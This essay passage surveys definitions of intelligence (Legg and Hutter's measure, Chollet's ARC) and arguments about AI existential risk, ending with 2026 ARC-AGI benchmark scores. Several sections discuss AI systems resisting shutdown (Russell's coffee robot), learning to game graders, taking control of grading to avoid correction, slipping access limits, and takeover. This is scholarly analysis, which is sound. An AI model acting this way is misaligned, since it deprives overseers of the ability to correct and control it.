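Legg and Hutter argued that the formula ranks simple agents sensibly. An agent that acts at random scores low. One that records which actions have brought reward after each observation does better, because it can exploit regularities in very many environments. It also beats Deep Blue, whose skill at chess adds only one small term to the sum. Longer memory and the ability to plan ahead raise the score further. AIXI, a theoretical agent that Hutter had described earlier and that no computer could run, scores highest. It considers every environment consistent with its experience, weights each by simplicity and chooses the action with the highest expected reward. Legg and Hutter weren't sure where people would rank,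 since much of the human brain is specialised for human senses, and they wondered whether some learning algorithms might score as well as people do.

### A toy case and the reference machine

Suppose there are only three environments, and two agents, A and B, have these scores:

| Environment | Complexity | Weight | A's score | B's score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 2 | 1/4 | 0.9 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 3 | 1/8 | 0.2 | 0.6 |
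| 3 | 5 | 1/32 | 0.1 | 0.9 |

A's total is 0.225 + 0.025 + 0.003, or 0.253. B's total is 0.125 + 0.075 + 0.028, or 0.228. A is more intelligent by this measure, although B does better in two of the three environments and has a much higher unweighted average.

Now suppose that environment 1 has complexity 3 and environment 2 has complexity 2. The agents behave as before, but A's total falls to 0.166 and B's rises to 0.241, so B now counts as more intelligent.

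Complexities can change like this because the length of a program depends on the language it is written in. A built-in command for shuffling cards, for example, makes programs for card games shorter. Legg and Hutter measured length on a *reference machine*, an idealised general-purpose computer that can imitate any other. Changing the machine adds at most a fixed number of bits to any complexity, namely the length of a program that translates between the two machines. Even a few bits matter in this measure, although a fixed number hardly matters for many purposes in mathematics. Ten extra bits divide an environment's weight by about a thousand, and in the toy case a change of one bit each way reversed the ranking.

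Legg and Hutter knew about the problem and suggested using only very simple reference machines. They expected that the choice among these would make little difference to highly intelligent agents. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (Leike and Hutter, 2015) showed how much the choice can matter without such a limit. It describes an environment that behaves normally as long as the agent follows one particular policy, such as pressing the same button every time, but gives no reward after the first departure from it. On some reference machines, this environment has such a short program that it outweighs nearly all other environments. The button-presser then scores almost as high as any agent can, and an AIXI built for a different machine can score close to the minimum. Leike and Hutter concluded that the measure is "entirely subjective".

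Leike and Hutter also proved that no agent does at least as well as another in every computable environment and better in at least one. For any way of behaving, however foolish, some environment rewards it and punishes the alternatives. This kind of comparison therefore can't be used to rank agents by intelligence without weights.

A reference machine with a trap built into it can fairly be called contrived, but to exclude contrived machines in general, we would need to know which machines are natural, and in 2015 Leike and Hutter saw no answer in sight. The formula therefore gives a different scale for every reference machine rather than one objective scale. Sensible-looking reference machines will probably give similar results for extreme cases such as Deep Blue and AIXI, but not for close ones.

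### Other objections to the weights

Even on a natural machine, the weights heavily favour simple environments. *Intelligence via ultrafilters* (2019) objects that environments of complexity 100 or less almost completely determine an agent's score, although almost all environments are more complex than that. The exact cut-off is doubtful, because as complexity rises, the number of environments grows nearly as fast as the weight of each one shrinks. But any single environment of complexity 100 has a weight of about 10^−30, so expertise in one complicated field adds almost nothing to an agent's score.

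*A Decision Theoretic Perspective on Artificial Superintelligence* (2025) welcomes the link between intelligence and good decisions in many environments but rejects the use of Occam's razor altogether. Legg and Hutter's number series shows that people treat simplicity as a guide, but not that one extra bit of complexity should halve an environment's weight. *Realist and Pluralist Conceptions of Intelligence and Their Implications on AI Research* (2025) raises the more basic concern that any set of weights assumes we can compare all environments on one scale. Someone who thinks musical skill and navigational skill are different kinds of intelligence won't accept a total, whatever the weights are.

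### A definition that nobody can compute

No program can find the length of the shortest program in every case, so nobody can calculate Υ exactly. Legg and Hutter replied that they were offering a definition, not a test. They compared it to the mathematical definition of a random sequence as one with no pattern that would allow a shorter description. In practice, mathematicians can check only for particular patterns. If they defined randomness by those checks, someone could construct a regular sequence that passed them all.

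The reply is a good one as long as workable tests can come close to the definition. Legg and Hutter proposed running an agent in randomly generated environments and weighting the results by a complexity measure that is computable because it takes running time into account. José Hernández-Orallo's C-Test had already done something similar with letter series. In that test, the series a, d, g, j (next letter m) has complexity 9, and c, a, b, d, b, c, c, e, c, d (next letter d) has complexity 14. People took the test with reasonable results, but it doesn't measure whether an agent learns by acting, because the agent's answers don't affect the next question. In *An Approximation of the Universal Intelligence Measure* (2011), Legg and Veness worked on turning the full definition into a practical test.

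*Watts-Per-Intelligence* (2025), a paper on the energy that intelligence requires, simplifies the measure by replacing the infinite sum with a weighted list of tasks. Anyone can compute that score, but someone has to choose the tasks and the weights. Legg and Hutter made the same objection in 2007 to an earlier plan to rate machines by their results in games and other tasks.

Legg and Hutter haven't abandoned the idea. Both co-wrote *From AGI to ASI* (Genewein, Franklin and colleagues, 2026), a Google DeepMind report on what might follow artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as people across most cognitive tasks. The report treats machine intelligence as a continuum with "Universal AI" at its theoretical end. It uses trends in computing power and benchmark scores to estimate how fast AI might move along that continuum.

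### Efficiency and goals

Υ doesn't take into account how much computation an agent uses. The philosopher Ned Block had imagined a machine that passes the Turing test by looking up every reply in an impossibly large table, and most people hesitate to call such a machine intelligent. Legg and Hutter answered that they didn't care how an agent works if it succeeds across a huge range of problems. They added that if a rat could learn and solve problems as well as a person, we wouldn't call it more intelligent than the person because its brain was smaller. That seems right about the rat, but the table is a harder case, because whoever filled it in had already solved every problem. Υ does favour agents that learn from little experience, since slow learners miss rewards, but François Chollet's 2019 measure makes the efficiency of learning new skills central.

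The agent's goal is also fixed in the formula: it is to collect the reward that the environment supplies. Schank's intentionality required an entity to know what it wants, and Υ has no term for that. A highly intelligent agent that didn't care about reward would score no better than a stupid one. Legg and Hutter conceded that an agent without goals might be intelligent in an abstract sense, but thought its intelligence would be unobservable and of no practical consequence. *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence* (2026) avoids the difficulty by measuring the computing capacity that makes achieving goals possible, without specifying any goals.

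Legg and Hutter admitted that reward doesn't really come from the environment, since the universe doesn't define what is good for a particular agent. In people, an internal process produces pain when a hand is burnt. But if the agent controlled its own reward, a perfect agent would always give itself the maximum, which they compared to taking drugs. They thought a goal system separate from both the agent and the environment would be more accurate, but they left reward in the environment for simplicity. The agent can therefore learn what earns reward but cannot decide what should earn it. Writers on existential risk later disagreed about whether such an agent could be generally intelligent.

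## What intelligence means in arguments about existential risk, 1965 to 2026

An existential risk is a danger that could wipe out humanity. In the usual argument that AI poses one, people build a machine more intelligent than they are, it or its successors become far more intelligent still, people lose control, and the machine pursues goals that conflict with human survival. A definition of intelligence that makes one step of this argument convincing can make the next one doubtful.

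### Good's ultraintelligent machine

The statistician I. J. Good defined an ultraintelligent machine in *Speculations Concerning the First Ultraintelligent Machine* (1965) as one that "can far surpass all the intellectual activities of any man however clever". Designing machines is one of those activities, so it could design better machines than people can. Good thought that an "intelligence explosion" would unquestionably follow and leave human intelligence far behind. In his view, people would never need to invent anything else, provided the machine was "docile enough to tell us how to keep it under control".

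Good didn't have to say what intelligence is, because he defined an ultraintelligent machine as one that far surpasses people at all intellectual activities. Designing machines is one of those activities, so such a machine is by definition a better designer than we are. But a machine that surpassed people only at designing machines could also start an intelligence explosion, even if it couldn't write a sonnet or hold a conversation. By Schank's list of features, it might barely count as intelligent.

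The philosopher David Chalmers put the reasoning into explicit steps in *The Singularity* (2010). He uses "AI+" for a machine more intelligent than the most intelligent human, and "AI++", or superintelligence, for one as far beyond that human as the human is beyond a mouse. AI+ would be better than people at designing machines, so it could design a machine more intelligent than any that people can design. AI+ is itself a machine that people designed, so it could design something more intelligent than itself. The same reasoning applies to each new machine, up to AI++. "Singularity" is another name for this intelligence explosion.

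Chalmers acknowledged that the argument assumes we can compare the intelligence of different systems. Anyone who thinks there are several kinds of intelligence with no common scale will find "AI++" hard to make sense of. He also defined intelligence purely by behaviour for this argument, which sets aside the question of consciousness. A machine with superintelligent outputs will transform the world whether or not it has a mind.

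Even if the machines can be ranked, an explosion requires that the gains from one machine to the next don't shrink too quickly, and nothing in Good's definition guarantees that. Suppose the first new machine gains 10 points on some scale and each later one gains half as much as the one before. Every machine is more intelligent than its designer, but the total gain never reaches 20 points. The computer scientist Toby Walsh raised similar objections, pointing out that the same growth can look exponential on one scale and ordinary on another, and that a dog will never beat a decent human at chess however fast it thinks.

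Chalmers separates the intelligence explosion from a "speed explosion", which needs no gain in intelligence beyond the human level. Suppose computers double in speed for every two years of design work, and machines as capable as people take over that work. The first doubling takes two years, the next takes one, the next takes six months, and the infinite series fits into four years. Physical limits would stop the doublings long before then, but machines that think much faster than people could still be very hard to control. The dog example doesn't answer this argument, because these machines start at the human level.

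Good wrote in his abstract that human survival "depends on the early construction of an ultraintelligent machine", so he was not mainly issuing a warning. He raises control only in the condition that the machine be docile, and a machine can surpass people at every intellectual activity without being docile.

### Any level of intelligence, almost any goal

In *The Superintelligent Will*, the philosopher Nick Bostrom (2012) explained why the machine might not be docile. He proposed the *orthogonality thesis*, which holds that nearly any level of intelligence can be combined with nearly any final goal. A final goal is something an agent wants for its own sake, while an instrumental goal is a step towards something else. Bostrom's examples of final goals include counting grains of sand and making as many paperclips as possible.

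The thesis is easy to accept if intelligence means skill at finding ways to achieve a given goal, which is roughly how Bostrom used the word in that paper. For example, if a programmer reversed the sign of every score that Shannon's chess program gives to a position, the program would search just as well for ways to lose.

The orthogonality thesis is only a claim about what is possible, and a sand-counting machine might seem harmless. Bostrom's second claim, the *instrumental convergence thesis*, is that sufficiently intelligent agents with very different final goals will pursue similar intermediate goals, because the same things are useful to almost all of them. An agent is more likely to reach its goal if it keeps running, has more resources, improves its own abilities and doesn't let anyone change the goal. The computer scientist Stuart Russell, who co-wrote the textbook on rational agents,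 gives the example of a robot that fetches coffee. Even if nobody builds in a wish to survive, the robot has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee when it is off.

In *AGI Safety Literature Review* (2018), Everitt, Lea and Hutter connected this argument to Legg and Hutter's definition of intelligence as the ability to achieve goals in a wide range of environments. They wrote that the definition "measures what matters for control". If two agents with conflicting goals share an environment, the more intelligent one will typically get its way. People should therefore expect to lose to a much more intelligent machine unless its goals match theirs.

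That is nearly true by definition if we read Legg and Hutter's sentence informally, but it doesn't follow from their formula. The formula gives more weight to simple environments, so a contest with people over electricity and computers, which would be a very complicated environment, would add almost nothing to an agent's score. An agent could score higher than any human and still lose that contest. Control also depends on where each side starts, since a brilliant prisoner has less control than a dull guard. The argument depends on skill at getting things done in our world against opposition, and a general score may be only a rough guide to that skill.

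### Müller and Cannon's objection

The philosophers Vincent Müller and Michael Cannon thought the argument used "intelligence" in two senses. Müller and Cannon (2021), in *Existential risk from AI and orthogonality*, reconstructed it like this:

1. Superintelligent AI is a realistic prospect, and people would not be able to control it.
2. Any level of intelligence can go with any goals.
3. Therefore, superintelligent AI poses an existential risk.

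They accept both premises, but only if "intelligence" has a different meaning in each. The first premise is about *general intelligence*, the kind people have, only more of it. Bostrom's 2014 book defines a superintelligence as an intellect that greatly exceeds people "in virtually all domains of interest". The second premise is about *instrumental intelligence*, the ability to find ways to achieve a given goal. If the meanings differ, the premises can't be combined and the conclusion doesn't follow.

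Müller and Cannon then tried to repair the argument by using "intelligence" in the same sense throughout. If both premises were about general intelligence, they thought, the second would need substantial new arguments. People can think about their goals, including on ethical grounds, and sometimes change them. Someone raised to care only about paperclips could come to see that as a strange way to live. An intellect that greatly exceeds people in virtually every domain should be able to do the same.

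Now suppose both premises are about instrumental intelligence. Programs that play chess or Go far better than any human have plenty of it within their games, but they threaten nobody because they process nothing outside the board. To give a dangerous example, writers have to describe a machine that can reason about more than the game. In one such example, a computer told to maximise its chess performance works out that it needs electricity, more computing power and its own survival, and may conclude that killing everyone is the safest way to get them. Müller and Cannon replied that a machine able to reason beyond the game like this has the flexibility of general intelligence. An adult playing chess with a small child can also reason beyond the game, decide that the point is for both of them to enjoy it, and let the child win.

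Müller and Cannon illustrated the problem with an imaginary Go program called AlphaGo+++. In the usual story, the program can work out that it could win by robbing a bank and bribing its opponent, that it can't win if someone turns it off, and that killing all humans would improve its chances. But it apparently can't conclude that keeping a promise is better than breaking one, or that some things matter more than winning at Go. They asked why its reasoning would stop there. They doubted that any single notion of intelligence is general enough to make a machine an existential risk yet too narrow to let it reflect on its goals.

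They claimed that nobody had yet produced a sound version of the argument, though they thought they might have missed one. They did not conclude that AI is safe, and they thought that highly capable instrumental AI could do great damage if people designed or used it badly.

### Häggström's reply

The mathematician Olle Häggström replied within months in *AI, orthogonality and the Müller-Cannon instrumental vs general intelligence distinction* (2021), arguing that both premises need only instrumental intelligence. He agreed that a superintelligent machine could reflect on its final goal, because otherwise it wouldn't be superintelligent. He thought it might sometimes do so, though nobody knows how often, but he expected it to change the goal only rarely.

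Suppose a machine whose goal is to maximize the number of paperclips considers switching to the goal of protecting ecosystems. It would judge the switch by its current goal, so it should nearly always keep that goal. An exception would be if a more powerful machine threatened to destroy every paperclip it found unless the first machine switched, and promised to maintain 10^17 paperclips if it did. The first machine would then change its goal, because doing so would lead to more paperclips.

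Häggström also found an ambiguity in the claim that AlphaGo+++ can't "access" certain thoughts. It can consider whether killing everyone is bad. Whether it reaches that conclusion depends on what "bad" means and whether the statement is true, since greater intelligence doesn't make false conclusions more likely. If "bad" means "leads to fewer wins at Go", killing everyone is bad only if it has that effect. If "bad" means "causes a great deal of suffering", the machine can conclude that killing everyone is bad but has no reason to care.

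This last point answers most of what Müller and Cannon said about AlphaGo+++. The orthogonality thesis concerns what an agent pursues, not what it can think about or believe. A machine could pass an ethics examination, predict exactly what a good person would do, and use that knowledge to win at Go. So it can have the broad understanding that makes it dangerous and still keep its goal.

Häggström's claim that all intelligence is instrumental is less secure. The biologist Patrik Lindenfors had asked him why a supremely intelligent paperclip maximiser couldn't see that protecting ecosystems is a worthier goal and switch to it. Häggström answered that a machine that did so would never have had paperclips as its final goal, and that its goal must have been something like "make paperclips until you find something worthier". We can redescribe any change of goal this way, so no example could count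 against his claim. He admitted that the answer was somewhat circular, because it assumes that machines can have stable final goals.

He also allowed for one way in which Müller and Cannon might be right. Their hope that reflection will save us requires that objective moral truths exist, that any sufficiently intelligent agent can discover them, and that discovering them compels the agent to act on them. He called this the *Moral Realism Tall Order*, and he doubted it. Even if it holds, we may not be safe. If morality demands as much pleasure as possible, a perfectly moral machine might turn all available matter into whatever feels pleasure most efficiently, which would not be human brains. Müller and Cannon themselves said there are some arguments that human extinction would be the best outcome, but thought it would then be odd to call extinction a "risk".

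Müller and Cannon were right that some writers move between two definitions, and that a machine confined to a board game is no model for one that takes over the world. But the argument survives if its defenders state it in terms of practical ability. People might build a machine that is much better than they are at achieving goals in the real world. That ability doesn't guarantee goals that people can live with, and if developers also fail to give the machine such goals, the result could be catastrophic. The argument doesn't require that the machine be unable to reflect, that it be certain to escape control, or that its goals never change. If its goals do change, they may not improve. People are the only general intelligences we know well, and after thousands of years of reflection they still pursue very different ends, some of them monstrous.

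The objection does weaken confidence that a machine would pursue one goal forever. Häggström, following a suggestion by the researcher Stuart Armstrong, described an intermediate possibility in which reflection leads machines towards one of several stable sets of goals. Developers would then have to make sure that a machine starts near a good set. The restated argument also has a premise that isn't about intelligence, which is that developers may fail to give the machine suitable goals. The orthogonality thesis shows that they could fail but not how likely failure is, and most of the disagreement about the size of the risk concerns that likelihood.

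### Schank: machines with no wants

Schank and Brooks had opposite accounts of intelligence, but both dismissed the danger. Schank (2015), in *Machines That Think Are In The Movies*, wrote that "there is nothing we can produce that anyone should be frightened of". One of his examples was Watson, an IBM program that played the television quiz *Jeopardy!* A clue asked for the anatomical oddity of the gymnast George Eyser. Watson answered "What is a leg?" and lost the point, because the oddity was that Eyser was missing a leg. Schank concluded that Watson knew the names of body parts but didn't know what an oddity was.

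Schank's complaints about machines closely match three of his features of intelligence: internal knowledge, intentionality and learning. In a 2014 essay, he said that a program he was writing to talk with people about medicine was not intelligent, because it had no self-knowledge and didn't know what it knew. He contrasted computers with children, who have their own wants from an early age and ask their own questions. He wrote that a chess computer will never get bored with chess and want to learn another game.

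The machines Schank described weren't intelligent by his definition, but that doesn't mean they were harmless. The softbot that Weld and Etzioni imagined, which frees disk space by deleting irreplaceable files, needs no self-knowledge or curiosity. A machine that did meet Schank's definition would, if anything, be more worrying, because it would know its own goals, adapt its plans to new situations and learn from its mistakes, much like the machine Bostrom warned about.

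Schank ruled that machine out with a different argument. He thought people would use an intelligent robot as a household servant and would have no reason to make it able to form a union with other servants. In his view, human servants can be annoying because they have human needs, which computers lack. But a machine without human needs can still resist being switched off because it couldn't finish its task afterwards, as Russell's coffee robot shows. Schank's point about what people want to buy is reasonable, but it has nothing to do with what intelligence is.

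In *AI?* (2008), Schank had been more hopeful about machines. He recalled telling reporters in the 1970s and 1980s that machines would be as smart as people within his lifetime, which seemed safe to say because nobody could tell him he was wrong. He no longer believed this, but he still thought people could create very intelligent machines, though not ones like us. His later essay emphasizes how little computers resemble people, but it gives no reason to think that intelligent machines unlike us would be safe.

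### Brooks: no hands, and no understanding

Brooks gave his reasons over several years, beginning with *Artificial intelligence is a tool, not a threat* (Robohub, 2014). He called it a mistake to worry about malevolent AI "anytime in the next few hundred years". Such a machine would need an intention to harm people, a direct understanding of the world, an understanding of people deep enough to outwit them, and hands or other tools better than people's. He thought the Roomba, a floor-cleaning robot from his former company, might have more intention than any other robot in the world. It avoids falling down stairs and circles a dirty patch until its sensors no longer detect dirt in the air flow. But it doesn't distinguish people from other obstacles, and it has no concept of a house. Brooks wrote that, with spectacular luck, AI might have the intentionality of a lizard in thirty years.

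The demand for hands fits Brooks's physical grounding hypothesis, but the phrase "other tools" weakens that demand considerably. A program that can send messages, move money or hire people has tools without a body, as Etzioni's softbots did. The argument from Good to Bostrom also doesn't require malevolence, because a machine whose goal is to make paperclips needn't have any feelings about people.

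In *Mistaking Performance For Competence Misleads Estimates Of AI's 21st Century Promise*, Brooks (2015) partly blames the word "intelligence" for the fear of runaway AI. He calls it a *suitcase word*, Minsky's term for a word that packs in many meanings. When a person does something well, we can usually guess what else that person can do, and we wrongly make the same guess about machines. A program of the time could label a photograph as a baby with a stuffed toy, but it might also have given that label to a grotesque collage of baby parts, and it couldn't have told a robot where to hold the baby's bottle.

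That is a good reason not to treat success on one task as a definition of intelligence, but it is reassuring about danger only for as long as machines stay narrow. In a longer essay, Brooks (2017) listed questions that an image-labelling program had no chance of answering, such as whether a person can eat a Frisbee and whether a three-month-old can play with one. He added that no program could understand a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming class. Language models now do both easily. Brooks may still be right that they lack some of the competence we would expect in a person, but he used these examples to show how far away the danger was.

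In the 2017 essay, Brooks also considered a machine that isn't evil but doesn't share human values. He thought that any program smart enough to subvert human society in pursuit of a goal people had given it would also understand the trouble it was causing them. This resembles Müller and Cannon's objection, and Häggström's answer also applies, since the machine could understand the trouble and carry on. Brooks noted that people had lived with horses and used them for thousands of years without proving a single theorem about them. But the worry is about machines that, unlike horses, are better than people at planning.

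His more practical arguments are better. He expected machines to improve gradually, so that people would meet annoying ones long before dangerous ones and would adapt. He also pointed out that new factories still use controllers whose programs imitate the electrical relays of the 1960s, and that changing how a factory works can take weeks of rewiring. A machine trying to turn the world into paperclips would have to deal with these obstacles. Brooks had learned from his robots that the world is much messier than a programmer's description of it. This is a reason to expect a takeover to be slow or to depend on human help, but not to think it impossible.

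Brooks's definition affected which machines he took seriously. He described artificial general intelligence as autonomous agents that "operate much like beings in the world", and wrote that the recent successes of AI were nothing like this. Someone who starts from that description will look for danger in robotics laboratories and may pay too little attention to programs without bodies.

### Shared definitions, different fears

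A definition of intelligence does not settle how worried to be about AI. People who share a definition can disagree about the danger, and people who disagree about intelligence often agree about the danger. Brooks and Etzioni disagreed in the 1990s about whether research on intelligence needs robots. In 2017 Etzioni, by then head of the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, wrote a newspaper article against the idea that AI threatens human existence, and Brooks praised it.

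Turing refused to define thinking, but Häggström quotes him writing in 1951 that "we should have to expect the machines to take control". Like Good, the inventor Ray Kurzweil expects machines to surpass human intelligence, and he looks forward to what follows. Everitt and colleagues use a definition under which intelligence brings control, but they also report Eric Drexler's view that AI tools could take over AI research and become superhuman without any of them being an agent with long-term plans. Drexler's view casts doubt on whether people will build the dangerous kind of machine, without disputing the definition of intelligence.

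In *Smart Enough to Go Extinct?*, the philosopher David Klotz (2026) rejects Legg and Hutter's approach. He treats intelligence as a judgement about how well a system behaves in a particular situation, rather than as a property of the system. He nevertheless argues that general intelligence may be dangerous in itself, because it may be the only survival strategy in nature that creates existential threats to those that have it. Horseshoe crabs have lasted about 450 million years without it, roughly 1,500 times as long as *Homo sapiens*, who already face dangers of their own making. On this view, even an AI whose goals matched ours perfectly would have the same problem.

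The comparison is unfair because it sets a group of related crabs against a single species. Mammals, or even primates, would be a better match. Klotz's definition also fits poorly with his conclusion. If intelligence is only our judgement of behaviour in a situation, it's hard to see how it can have built-in features that endanger its owner. He could make the same argument more easily with the definition he rejects, which suggests that his worry comes from the history of species rather than his account of intelligence.

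Most of these differences are about how soon capable machines will arrive, whether they will pursue goals of their own, and whether developers can make those goals safe, rather than about how to define intelligence. Häggström put the chance of an AI-related existential catastrophe within a hundred years at around 10 per cent. Someone could accept all his definitions and still give a far lower figure because they are more optimistic about developers.

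### Power instead of intelligence

Some writers avoid the word "intelligence" altogether. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argued that the important question about AI concerns power, the ability to change one's environment. Modern people have much the same brains as people in the Stone Age, but their knowledge, tools and organisation let them alter the climate. On this view, we should ask how much power people will hand to AI systems and what controls they will keep, such as monitoring a system's actions and limiting what it can access.

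This view fits the case of the prisoner and the guard better than any measure of intelligence does. It also turns a question about the nature of minds into one that companies and governments can do something about. Its weakness is that people may not be the only ones who decide who gets power. If instrumental convergence is right, a capable agent has a reason to acquire more power than anyone gave it. Whether it can get round limits on its access and do so depends partly on the abilities that Good and Bostrom called intelligence.

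Kapoor and Narayanan kept much of this view in *The missing quadrant in responses to AI*, written with Rishi Bommasani in November 2026. They call AI transformative and expect its capabilities to keep improving quickly, but think that people and organisations, which change more slowly, will set the pace of its effects. They take seriously the possibility that AI will automate AI research, which is Good's first step. They don't assume that this automation leads to superintelligence, and Good's definition is no reason to assume it.

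### Training for high scores

Paul Christiano, a pioneer of training AI on human feedback, reached a much more alarming conclusion without needing a definition of intelligence either. At the Hinton Lectures in Toronto in November 2026, he said there was a high risk of an AI takeover within three years, Forbes Australia reported. He is concerned about how developers train models. Training rewards a model for getting high scores rather than for helping people, and models are learning to game the grading.

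The argument for how this could lead to a takeover begins with training, which strengthens whatever earns a high score. Usually that is good work, but sometimes it is work that only looks good to the grader, and a more capable model can find more ways to produce it. A model that has learnt to pursue the score itself might do best by taking control of the grading and stopping anyone from correcting it. Legg and Hutter had already noticed this problem in theoretical agents that control their own reward.

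Bostrom's orthogonality thesis showed only that a capable machine could have the wrong goals, whereas Christiano gives a reason why ordinary training might produce them. Müller and Cannon's distinction makes little difference to his argument, which requires only a machine that is good at getting high scores and can act outside the test. The last step is the uncertain one, because researchers who see a model cheat on a test can't infer that it would try to take over. The figure of three years is Christiano's own judgement.

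Brooks had described a mild case of the same fault in 2017. Someone buys an airline ticket to a city and then sees advertisements for tickets to that city on every web page. Brooks called this dumb and blamed "poorly designed evaluation functions". He took it as a sign that the system wasn't very capable, but making the system more capable would not correct what it maximises.

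## Tests and levels of general intelligence, 2019 to 2026

Poorly designed evaluation functions also make intelligence hard to measure, because developers can train a system for almost any test. Chollet, then at Google, built a definition of intelligence around this problem in *On the Measure of Intelligence* (2019). He argued that a machine's skill at a task is weak evidence of its intelligence, because its makers can produce as much skill as they like by adding built-in knowledge or training data.

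People have to learn chess, for example, so playing it well is a sign that they could learn other things, whereas a program's skill may come from programmers who worked out the method. Chollet concluded that skill at a task demonstrates intelligence only if the task is to acquire new skills across a broad range. On this view, people who accuse the critics of chess programs of moving the goalposts confuse the process of intelligence with its product.

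Chollet defined intelligence as the efficiency with which a system acquires new skills. With several terms left out, his formula divides the difficulty of generalising to a task (how far the task goes beyond what the system has encountered) by the sum of the system's relevant prior knowledge and its experience of the task, then averages the results over a range of tasks. Suppose two programs reach the same standard at a new card game whose difficulty is 12, in made-up units. Both start with 2 units of relevant knowledge, but one needs 4 units of practice and the other needs 400. The first scores 12/6, or 2, and the second scores 12/402, or about 0.03.

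Chollet's definition resembles Schank's demand for learning but is narrower in one respect. Schank wanted experience to change a program permanently. *PotARCin* (2026) points out that Chollet's own puzzles test learning within a single task, and that a system could then forget what it learned without lowering its score.

Chollet's formula also leaves out the skill a person already has, which most people would call intelligence. *On a measure of intelligence* (2024) accepts that efficient learning is a sign of intelligence but doubts that intelligence consists only of that. A doctor with forty years' experience may make brilliant diagnoses and be slow to learn a new card game, and the formula does not count the diagnoses themselves.

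### A grid puzzle and a maze

Chollet published his definition with a set of puzzles called the Abstraction and Reasoning Corpus (ARC). Each puzzle shows a few pairs of coloured grids, one before and one after some change. The solver has to work out the rule, apply it to a new grid and get every cell right.

In a simple puzzle of this kind, the first pair starts with the green outline of a square on a black grid, and in the finished grid the cells inside the outline have turned yellow. One rule that fits is "turn a black cell yellow if there is green to its left and to its right". The second pair contains two green outlines, one closed and one with a gap in its top edge, and only the inside of the closed one turns yellow. The first rule fails here, because the cells inside the open outline also have green on both sides. The rule must be to fill whatever the green completely encloses. The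 test grid has several new shapes, some closed and some open, and the solver has to colour the inside of the closed ones yellow.

Chollet chose puzzles that need only the basic knowledge of objects, numbers and space that a small child has, such as what "inside" means. He wanted people and machines to start with roughly the same knowledge, so that the result would depend on how well they learn from two or three examples.

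The latest version, ARC-AGI-3, replaces the grids with turn-based games that have no instructions, so players have to find out what the controls do and what counts as winning. *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*, by ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests, describes a maze-like game with guards and moving patrols. GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI released in September 2026, began by finding its way around. It then added the rules of combat and a model of how the patrols moved, writing a small program for each, and checked its predictions against what happened in the game. In that run it could execute code, which the human testers could not.

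### Scores on the three versions

The first version of ARC stayed hard for several years. ARC Prize replaced it with a harder set, ARC-AGI-2, on which the best entry in the 2025 competition scored 24 per cent, according to *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* (2026). By the summer of 2026 the leading commercial models had nearly solved both sets, though they used far more computing power than competition entries are allowed. The scores below come from ARC Prize's *Results*.

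| Model (2026) | ARC-AGI-1 | ARC-AGI-2 | ARC-AGI-3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6, 9 July | 97.5% | 92.5% | 7.8% |
| Claude Opus 5, 24 July | 97.5% | 90.4% | 30.2% |
| GPT-6, 2 September | 98.5% | 95.0% | 99.95% |
| Inkling 2 Small, 5 November | 96.5% | 81.7% | 2.6% |
| Claude Fable 5.2, 9 November | 98.5% | 93.8% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2, 17 November | 98.5% | 95.8% | 100% |

The rise on ARC-AGI-3 took eight weeks. The table also gives a reason to distrust any single version of the test. Inkling 2 Small, from the company Thinking Machines, solves more than four-fifths of ARC-AGI-2 but almost none of the games in ARC-AGI-3, and GPT-5.6 had similar results in July. If the grid puzzles in ARC-AGI-2 measured a general ability to learn unfamiliar things, a model that solved most of them should have solved more than 8 per cent of the games.

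GPT-6 Astra's result also depends heavily on the *harness*, the software that passes observations to a model, carries out its actions and manages its memory. With ARC Prize's standard harness, which keeps only the notes a model writes, Astra's best score was 62.7 per cent. ARC Prize found that also preserving the same model's hidden reasoning between requests raised the score to 99.9 per cent and lowered the cost.

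ARC Prize had expected models to need many more actions than people, even when the models won. It tested about 500 members of the public, who weren't chosen for skill at puzzles, and took the median number of actions on each level as the human baseline. With the more generous harness, Astra used fewer actions than the baseline on 96 per cent of levels, and about half as many on average, so in Chollet's terms it needed less experience than people did.

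Prior knowledge is harder to compare. The games require only basic prior knowledge, but a system can use more, and a language model has been trained on a large part of everything people have written. Developers can also practise on the games that ARC Prize has made public. Astra's notes show that it worked out new rules as it played, but nobody can quantify its prior knowledge, the other half of Chollet's denominator. Efficiency can also be measured in money or energy, with different results. *The ARC of Progress towards AGI* (2026) found that systems with similar accuracy on ARC differed more than a thousandfold in efficiency. Astra's best run cost about $19,000, while ARC Prize estimates that the energy a human brain uses in a 90-minute session would cost 0.6 cents as electricity.

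A correct answer may not show that the solver has learned a reusable skill. *PotARCin* raises this question about the first ARC set. A solver could fill green outlines correctly with a rule that fails on red ones, and a test that checks only the finished grid wouldn't reveal the flaw. *Definitional alignment before capability alignment* makes the broader complaint that ARC may measure aptitude for one class of puzzle.

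### Levels of AGI

*Levels of AGI* (2023), by Meredith Ringel Morris and colleagues at Google DeepMind, grades performance itself rather than a hidden ability behind it. One co-author is Shane Legg, whose universal intelligence gives every agent a single number. The 2023 framework uses two scales, which *Stop treating 'AGI' as the north-star goal of AI research* (2025) quotes. *Performance* is how a system compares with people at a given task, and *generality* is the range of tasks on which it reaches a given standard.

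The performance scale starts with no AI at level 0 and "Emerging" at level 1, about as good as an unskilled person. A system is "Competent" if it matches the 50th percentile of skilled adults, "Expert" if it matches the 90th and "Virtuoso" if it matches the 99th. "Superhuman" systems outperform everyone. The scale rates narrow and general systems separately. *Towards Building Specialized Generalist AI with System 1 and System 2 Fusion* (2024) lists Deep Blue as a narrow Virtuoso system in its version of the table. *Characterizing AI Agents for Alignment and Governance* (2025) classifies the general systems of about 2024 as only Emerging AGI.

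Under the levels that Morris and colleagues defined, a chess program can be superb but narrow, so no one has to settle the old argument about whether it thinks. Like Turing, they judged what a system can do and ignored how it does it. They didn't require a body, although they accepted that physical abilities would make a system more general.

The general column is hard to apply because a system has to reach the standard on *most* tasks. A system that performs at the 99th percentile on 60 per cent of tasks and at the 20th on the rest is a Virtuoso AGI if "most" means more than half, but isn't even Competent if it means 80 per cent. Present models are uneven in this way, so the meaning of "most" can matter more than the percentiles. *Defining AI Agents* (2026) reports a related criticism by Atoosa Kasirzadeh and Iason Gabriel, who objected that the framework classed every system as either narrow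 or general. They proposed five levels of breadth.

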